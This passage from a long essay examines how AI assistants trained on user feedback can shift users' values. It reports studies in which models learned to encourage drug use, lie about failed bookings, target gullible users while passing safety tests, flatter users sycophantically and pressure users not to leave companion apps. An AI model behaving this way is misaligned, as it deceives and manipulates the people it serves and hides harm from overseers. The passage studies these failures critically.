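T gives the probability of each possible next situation and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action. The reward becomes R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which depends on the person's cognitive state θ, so two versions of the same person can rate the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best for every version the person could become. A designer then has to choose which version's ratings count.

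Suppose Neil's assistant can spend a year either helping him bet or helping him stop. If it helps him bet, he gradually stops worrying about the rent and comes to care most about Saturdays. If it helps him stop, he becomes steadier but misses the excitement. Each course produces a different later Neil. The table gives invented ratings out of ten.

| What the assistant does | Rating by Neil now | Rating by the Neil it produces |
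|---|---|---|
| Helps him bet | 2 | 9 |
| Helps him stop | 8 | 7 |

An assistant that maximises later endorsement compares 9 with 7 and helps Neil bet, while one that serves his present values compares 2 with 8 and helps him stop. Neither is mistaken about Neil, since both have every rating in the table and every rating is sincere. Ruth's anxious articles, by contrast, increased her reading time, which was a poor proxy, and a better measure might have exposed the harm.

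Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

### Why asking afterwards is not enough

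Suppose the company surveys Neil at the end of the year and he sincerely answers 9. If the company tests both versions of the assistant on thousands of people like him, the betting version averages 9 and the other averages 7, so the company keeps the betting version. The 2 never appears in the results, because nobody who would give that answer is left to ask. A longer survey or more time to reflect wouldn't help, because the assistant has already helped change the people who are reflecting.

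*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI that behaves like a person, makes the same point about users who have gradually handed over their judgement. They may be entirely satisfied, so their consent is not evidence that they are still deciding for themselves. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised help with decisions, recommends measuring how far people move from their initial judgement, because trusting or liking an AI doesn't show whether it changed their decision.

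If the company had recorded Tuesday's 2, it would know that the two Neils disagree, but not which of them to believe. If Neil were instead a heavy drinker who dreads sobriety, he might rate a sober life 2 in advance and 9 a year later, and a life of slightly lighter drinking 8 in advance and 7 later. These numbers match those in the table, but most people would now side with the later Neil. Carroll and colleagues found that retelling their own examples could reverse people's intuitions without changing the mathematics, so the right choice may depend on facts that the model leaves out.

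One compromise is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal, described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), that people should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. If present Neil has weight w and the later Neil has 1 − w, helping him bet scores 2w + 9(1 − w) and helping him stop scores 8w + 7(1 − w). Helping him stop scores higher whenever w is greater than 1/4. But if the assistant could make the later Neil happy enough to answer 10 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 1/3. The weights therefore limit what the assistant gains by changing Neil but don't eliminate it, and someone still has to set them.

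Giving all the weight to the present self also has a drawback. The same work cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform what people value. An assistant that held users to their present values might keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose ratings count. They find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

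| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system accepts low ratings early on in order to create someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Old wants become locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
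| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better than that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Little may be permitted beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait |
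| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | A single version's objection can block useful help |

Real-time reward creates the same incentive that was behind Ruth's anxious articles, even though it seems fair to let each self judge its own moment. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a man called Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories −100, then becomes a believer and rates each later one +100, so the total is positive after three exposures.

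Initial reward would protect Bob, but not Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry. He turns out to hate it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to. Designers run the same risk if they make a system ignore any change in its user so that it has no reason to cause one.

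Carroll and colleagues' own cautious proposal is ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability). It allows a course of action only if every version of themselves the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If several courses pass, the system picks one for which there is no alternative that some version rates higher and none rates lower.

This rule would stop the assistant from helping Neil. Suppose he would rate being left alone 4 now, 3 if he had stopped betting, and 6 if he had become a happy gambler. The rule forbids helping him bet, because he now rates that 2. He now rates being helped to stop 8, and would rate it 7 once he had stopped, but as a happy gambler he would rate it only 5, less than the 6 he would give to being left alone. So the assistant must do nothing, because a version of Neil who may never exist would object. A designer could exclude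 any self that only illegitimate influence would produce, but would then have to judge which influence is legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Kanwal and Tran also consider the rule too conservative, and argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change that person. One limit, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when they look back from their final state. On its own, this would allow the assistant to help Neil bet. Another, inner coherence, caps the total conflict over time between the person's layers of preference. An assistant could satisfy that by persuading Neil to stop caring about the rent. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its other requirements, which are that the person's beliefs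 stay accurate, that the system does not manipulate the person, and that it leaves them more able to act.

### The Whispering Earring

In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) published a short story, now known as "The Whispering Earring", about perfect advice that nobody ever regrets taking. A magical earring tells its wearer what to do, and its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of. It has no aims of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, even if that is doing a poor job at work and going home to bed.

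At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests what to have for breakfast, and eventually it directs individual muscles with hisses and clicks that the wearer learns to obey by reflex. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, most of whom ended up rich and much loved, with large families. None regretted following the earring's advice. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the parts of the brain used for thought had wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours and then recommends locking it up where nobody can reach it.

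The story is usually read as a warning against handing one's decisions to a benevolent adviser. The wearers got everything they wanted, but less and less of the person who had wanted it remained. When a reader replied that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life, Alexander asked whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived her life better than she could.

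A 2026 defence of the earring answers that the wearers may have survived. They went on acting on their own goals and loving their families after their brains had wasted away, so their memories and values must have been stored in the earring, the only thing that could have held them. Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and on that view the wearers had moved to better hardware. The defence also compares the earring to medication for attention disorders, which helps people do what they already wanted to do.

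One objection is that the earring made better decisions than its wearers would have, so it wasn't simply running their minds elsewhere. A chess champion who copied a computer's moves would win more games but do less of the playing himself. A defender of the earring can reply that, if it were devoted to the wearer's happiness, it would let a chess lover play unaided. That reply works for the champion, who knows what he enjoys, but less well for Miriam, who needs to decide what to believe before anybody can say which life would make her happy.

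The earring's first words to every wearer are "Better for you if you take me off", and it never repeats them. People who find its record reassuring tend to overlook that everyone who kept it on had disobeyed its first piece of advice. According to the same book, every wearer who disobeyed the earring regretted it, so either they all regretted wearing it or the book left that regret out. On the defence's reading, the warning is a request for informed consent. That is possible, but the wearers' later contentment doesn't show that they were right to ignore it.

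According to a comment quoted in a Hacker News thread, *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, Alexander later wrote that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not about technology that isn't truly part of its user. This fits the story's closing remark that people's foolishness keeps their little freedom from being wasted. If he is right, making the earring unquestionably part of the wearer would not remove the danger, because someone who never chooses wrongly has no occasion to find out what they want.

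Another reader in the thread doubted that the earring could work. The reader wrote that people want cake and also want to be in shape, and that an adviser trying to serve both wants would soon go insane. The story avoids this problem by assuming that there is always one answer to what will make the wearer happiest. For Neil there are at least two answers, depending on which version of him the earring tries to please.

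### Does approval count if the assistant helped to produce it?

A user's approval can count even if the assistant helped to bring it about. Parents, teachers and therapists all shape the people who later thank them. If that influence made the thanks worthless, a pupil's gratitude could never be evidence of good teaching.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that half the changes an assistant brings about are good for its users, and that users later approve of 95% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. If a user approves, the chance that the change was good rises from 50% to

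0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

If the assistant is so persuasive that users also approve of 90% of the bad changes, the chance that an approved change is good is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the company learns almost nothing from their approval. A good teacher gives pupils the means to reject what they learned, and some do, so the gratitude of the others is evidence that the teaching was good.

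*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reaches a compatible view from welfare economics. It distinguishes between satisfying wants that a system has induced and the flourishing that comes with commitments people made knowingly, endorse on reflection and can still revise. An assistant may faithfully pursue a user's stated goal while making that goal steadily harder to reconsider.

People can also have preferences about how they change. On Tuesday, Neil might say that he wants to lose the urge to bet but keep his worry about the rent. Losing either would end his inner conflict, but he would welcome only one. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly represent such a preference, and suggest extending it so that people can rate the change from one set of values to another. This would deal with Neil's case, but such ratings can't settle the question on their own,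 because in January Miriam would have said that she wanted to lose her doubts and keep her faith.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral preferences shift over time, argues that designers need to know why a preference changed before they can decide whether AI should follow it. An assistant has more reason to follow a view that someone reached by deliberating than one that simply drifted. *Situating Vulnerability* suggests checking whether the person had real alternatives, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

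By these tests, what Miriam wants in September has a strong claim to be served if she came to want it through months of reading and arguing with people on both sides. The claim is weaker if the assistant showed her arguments against religion because they kept her reading, even though she is just as sincere. Neil's wish to bet on Friday has a poor claim either way, since it returns with each weekend's matches and he disowns it every Tuesday.

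### Being the author of one's acts

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, is one way to describe what the earring's wearers lost. It treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and close relationships. Autonomy here means experiencing one's actions as one's own, which is more than getting the option one asked for.

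The theory distinguishes motives by how far people have made them their own. Neil might stop betting because the assistant blocks the bookmaker's website, or because its reminders make him ashamed. He might stop because he sees that the rent matters more, or because he has come to think of himself as someone his family can rely on. He would place no Saturday bets in any of these cases, so an assistant that only counted bets could not tell them apart. The theory predicts that he is more likely to stay off betting without the assistant if his reason is the rent or his family, and a researcher could test this by switching the assistant off for a few months.

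Autonomy in this sense doesn't require independence. Neil can give his bank card to his sister every Friday and the decision to stop is still his own, as it is for Pettit's drinker who hands a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a guardian assistant, but it does suggest that Neil should understand and agree with the reasons for what it does. One reader of Alexander's story similarly proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two a week, and removing it for a month if it ever gave advice without an apparent, plausible reason.

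People sometimes notice that they were not the author of something they did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users later regretted sending personal messages the assistant had written for them, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These cases show that users can recognise some failures afterwards. They don't show how many go unrecognised, because people who never notice have nothing to report, and the study could examine only single conversations, not how a person's values changed over months.

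People can also be mistaken in feeling that a decision was their own. Another of Alexander's readers imagined "consequence glasses", which make honest people look well dressed and bad career moves sound annoying. Wearers make all their own decisions and feel in charge, but the glasses determine what attracts them. If an assistant controls what its user notices, asking whether a decision felt like the user's own has the same weakness as asking whether they approve of it.

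Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive rule for how best to serve a person whose values change, but point out that people usually help one another acceptably without one. A friend of Neil's might suggest that he wait until morning before placing a bet, if that is what Neil asked for on Tuesday. A friend of Miriam's would probably help her talk to her parents, whatever she had said in January.

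The January and Tuesday requests also differ in how they would affect later decisions. A delay before betting slows an impulse and leaves Neil free to change his mind about the bet or the delay itself. Miriam asked the assistant to keep unsettling arguments away from her, which would have removed one way she could change her mind. An assistant can respect both people by helping Neil keep to his delay and helping Miriam pray, while declining to hide the arguments from her.

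## What assistants learn when they are trained to please

A designer who has decided which of Neil's wants to serve still has to train a model to serve them. Neil's reactions are one of the cheapest signals to train on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies find such feedback attractive because users supply it free, satisfying them is good for business, and their ratings help a model adapt to each person. Training on those ratings can also teach a model to steer its users, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

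### From a rating to a changed reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models. The company gives a model a prompt, scores its reply, and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

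Suppose that on Friday Neil asks about a bet he is thinking of placing. The model drafts four replies, and a second program, trained on past thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, predicts how well users would like each one. A reply that praises his knowledge of football scores 0.8. One that simply gives the odds scores 0.6, one that explains the bookmaker's margin scores 0.4, and one that mentions the rent scores 0.2. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each reply with the rest of its group:

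A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

Here r_i is the score of reply i, μ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With μ = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.22, A is about +1.3 for the praise and about −1.3 for the reminder about the rent. The software then changes the model's weights to make replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Each change is tiny, but after many thousands of them the model will praise readily and seldom mention the rent. The model learns to encourage gambling although nobody asked for that, and even if every user rated the replies sincerely.

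If most users prefer frankness, their ratings may protect Neil when the model has no information about its users, because it then has to treat them all alike. A personalised model can treat users differently. In the table, which uses invented figures, 98% of users prefer a frank reply and 2% reward encouragement.

| How the model replies | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Overall |
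|---|---|---|---|
| Frankly to everyone | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| With encouragement to everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| With encouragement only to those who reward it | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

The last policy scores highest, but a model can follow it only if it can tell the two groups apart, which a memory of past chats would help it do. The company would see approval rise by one percentage point, and 98 users in 100 would notice nothing wrong. A model has less opportunity to target paid raters in this way because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it generally has no information about the particular rater who will judge it.

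### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would find that policy by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones and used the new version in the next round.

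The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for help with a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

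The original model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some cases where people were weighing up a harmful act. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. The notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and everyone else as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the others suitable advice. It did the same when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible, so it seems to need only some detectable difference between the groups.

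The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original.

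The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is a problem for advocates of guardian assistants, because a good guardian would give the same kind of justification. A sincere-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is protecting its user.

These results show what optimisation can do if such users exist, but they don't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to reward, and they concede that the setting about first-time harmful choices is unrealistic. The models were also small, although the harmful behaviour appeared in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 too. Training the model to plan up to ten steps ahead did not make it noticeably worse, because the training became unstable. The experiment therefore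 doesn't confirm the prediction of Carroll and colleagues' influenceable-reward model that planning ahead gives a system more reason to change its user.

### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

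OpenAI later said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also reported that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence at the time that memory did so in general.

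None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The update did well on those tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when users like it.

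OpenAI's account is the best evidence that the mechanism works outside the laboratory, because the company could see the training data. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. The updated model was sycophantic towards users in general, which is partly why OpenAI noticed within days. If it had flattered only the 2% who rewarded flattery, it would probably have drawn far fewer complaints.

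### How much do people reward agreement?

Researchers at Meta have found that this happens only partly because people like to hear that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first separates agreement from sycophancy. Telling Ruth that she is right is sycophantic only if she isn't, or if the matter calls for some qualification. The paper then examines three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies.

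In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people chose the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the replies were equally agreeable. This gap of 8.6 percentage points was similar to the 10.6-point gap in an Anthropic dataset built with paid crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was only 1.5 points.

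Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made moral claims that were wrong, the gap grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A company's picture of its users' tastes therefore depends on whom it asks and how. The ratings people give while using a product are probably more like those in Chatbot Arena than those in a study of values.

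Companies also use language models as judges in training, and these judges can reward sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on instructions for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they expected them to increase sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had mixed results. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can produce sycophancy, but not how often they do.

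Anthropic has evidence from its own users. Sharma and colleagues, who described the people who regretted sending messages Claude had written, also examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or that the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

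Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it, received fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false, and had acted on it, still received more than average. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but the same ratings can reward harm that users don't notice. The comparison has limits, because only some people leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

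Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen one was disempowering. Unlike the users who left ratings, who seemed to prefer disempowering replies, the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them.

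### What memory adds

Knowledge of a user can make an assistant more agreeable even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 trained models the same 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

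The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from people who seemed open to it. This difference resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced, but is much milder. User ratings didn't necessarily cause it, since a model could also learn to humour stubborn people from ordinary human writing.

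How an assistant stores what it knows may also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that read their past chats in full with models that use memory systems, which extract selected information from those chats. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy, and the extraction step caused a substantial part of the increase. Extraction may do this by removing context. If Neil once boasted about his eye for football and then described losing £200, the full chat contains both, but the stored note might keep only the boast.

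Memory also lets assistants be sycophantic in a new way, by confirming memories they do not have. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, checks for this, as well as whether they accept a user's false facts and whether they always take the user's side in moral disputes. Neil might claim, for example, that the assistant agreed last week that a small bet would be fine. If the assistant goes along with this, it lets him change the resolution he made on Tuesday.

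Personalisation doesn't always make a model more compliant, though. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of the nine models tested offered more emotional support once they had information about the user. But when people asked open-ended questions about their personal lives, the personalised replies were less likely to accept their framing of the problem. Ruth's sister might likewise sympathise with her about the bypass, then ask whether it is really what is upsetting her. A company that measured only warmth, or only agreement, would detect just one of these effects.

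### Advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy matters more if it changes what people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed their users' actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but on average the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The readers can be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues note that their verdicts probably reflect American norms.

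In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and others to one that endorsed them less often. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were surer than the other group that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. In another experiment, 804 people read about somebody else's dispute and a single reply to it, and the effects were two to three times as large.

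Even so, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may help explain the result. If Ruth asks an assistant about an argument with her sister, only Ruth rates the answer. Even if she rates it honestly, a system trained on her reactions gets no direct information about any harm the advice did to her sister.

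The experiment compared two chatbots but had no control group without one, so it cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the franker one made them more willing. It also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not whether they actually apologised. A three-week study of sycophancy has since examined how such advice affects people over a longer period.

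### Companions that delay goodbyes

Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, often earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model chatted with each app, said goodbye 200 times, and recorded the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret, or described physically holding the user back. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used these tactics.

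The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot companion. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy plea not to leave kept them for 42 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised secret, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go.

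The study doesn't show where the tactics came from. A designer may have written them, the apps' training may have rewarded them, or the models may have picked them up from stories about clinging lovers. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without them. Companies might also have a selfish reason to stop, because in a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. A company would notice this only if it measured people's behaviour over months, because judging each message by whether the user replied would reveal only the increase in replies.

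### The advertiser's objective

General-purpose assistants had fewer reasons of this kind to hold people's attention until they began to carry advertising. Before they did, Joshi argued in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (2024) that they already had a business incentive to give customers the answers they wanted. OpenAI gained a further incentive in February 2026, when it began showing advertisements to American adults who use ChatGPT's free tier or Go, a cheaper subscription. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that it covered 89 countries in October and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused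 ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that outside advertising platforms would help to sell the remaining space.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertising. OpenAI labels each advertisement, keeps it separate from the answer, and does not let advertisers see anyone's chats. During its test, it kept advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalised advertising, and those on the free tier can avoid advertisements entirely by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimises for "what's most helpful to you".

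The advertisements have a different objective. OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, by past chats and memory. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a user intends over several turns of conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay for each click or have the system aim for an outcome, such as a purchase. This system, which runs alongside the assistant, directly optimises for users' behaviour. It comes closer to the "intention economy" that Chaudhary and Penn warned of than anything available in 2024, although OpenAI sells access to people at the moment of decision, not the record of what they said.

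Separating answers from advertisements is a real safeguard. If Ruth asks how to cook for her father and sees a labelled advertisement for a meal kit, she knows that somebody paid for it. But even if no advertiser ever affects an answer, OpenAI has a reason to value engagement, because more conversation creates more space for advertising. Answers can also be flattering without any advertiser's influence if a company judges helpfulness partly by whether users like them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI reports that its measures of trust have stayed strong since advertising began, but users liked the GPT-4o update too, so their trust doesn't rule out flattery.

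The separation between advertisements and answers may also become harder to see. In April, The Next Web (2026) described plans for advertisements that hold a conversation with the user, and warned that these could make it difficult to tell commercial replies from ordinary ones. OpenAI has since added a visual format, announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and in August it promised to explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with users. Ruth could see the label on such an advertisement, but not what OpenAI had rewarded when training the model that wrote the answer above it.

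### How common is the problem, and can companies fix it?

Severe cases are rare. In the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues collected during one week of December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or personal decisions was less common. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because some users never mention the harm in the chat.

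Software development lowers the averages because it made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had at least moderate disempowerment potential. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. A guardian assistant would spend much of its time on such matters, so the 8% is a better guide to its risks than the averages, even though many of those cases were only moderate. Even a low rate can produce many cases when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if it had the same rate as Claude.

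The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and the people leaving ratings may also have changed. They may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or may have had fewer simple errors to complain about as the models improved. The trend therefore doesn't show that Claude became more sycophantic.

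There is good evidence that companies can reduce sycophancy. When the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested had no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement on the same messages ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. This much variation would be surprising if training a model to please people always made it sycophantic. To reduce sycophancy, Community Alignment suggests asking a wider range of people and asking them about values. Companies can also check how often the training data reward agreement with users who are wrong, and rebalance the data before training.

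A low score on such a test is reassuring about single replies to fictional people, but less so about replies to a real user who returns every day. Li and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, while the assistant gradually learns which explanations that person accepts and offers more of them. They present this as a possibility to investigate, not an observation. To test it, a researcher would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with others whose assistants did not adapt.

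## How far can a personalised assistant move people?

An assistant trained to please people or sell to them can steer them only if it can change what they think and do. Researchers have measured whether people's opinions changed after one conversation with a chatbot, given people a chance to act immediately afterwards, and followed people who used a chatbot repeatedly for days or weeks. One kind of result does not reliably predict the others, because a method that changes opinions well may be bad at getting people to act.

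*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises randomised trials with nearly 100,000 participants at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. AI systems deceived people more successfully than humans did, and Gausen puts the persuasive effect of the leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points. People who kept returning to a companionable chatbot wanted more of its company while enjoying it less. Gausen concludes that AI systems can already influence people. But the chatbots in the trials on opinions had no history with the people they talked to, which limits what the trials can show about a personalised assistant.

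### Opinions in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' later ratings, adjusted for their first ratings.

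The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters from the world championships. The debaters researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people by 13.9 points on average, about six points more than the debaters did, and no individual human persuader did better than the AI. In the third experiment, professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, also moved people about six points less than the AI did.

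The researchers then gave debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI restricted to writing at a debater's speed and length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
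| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
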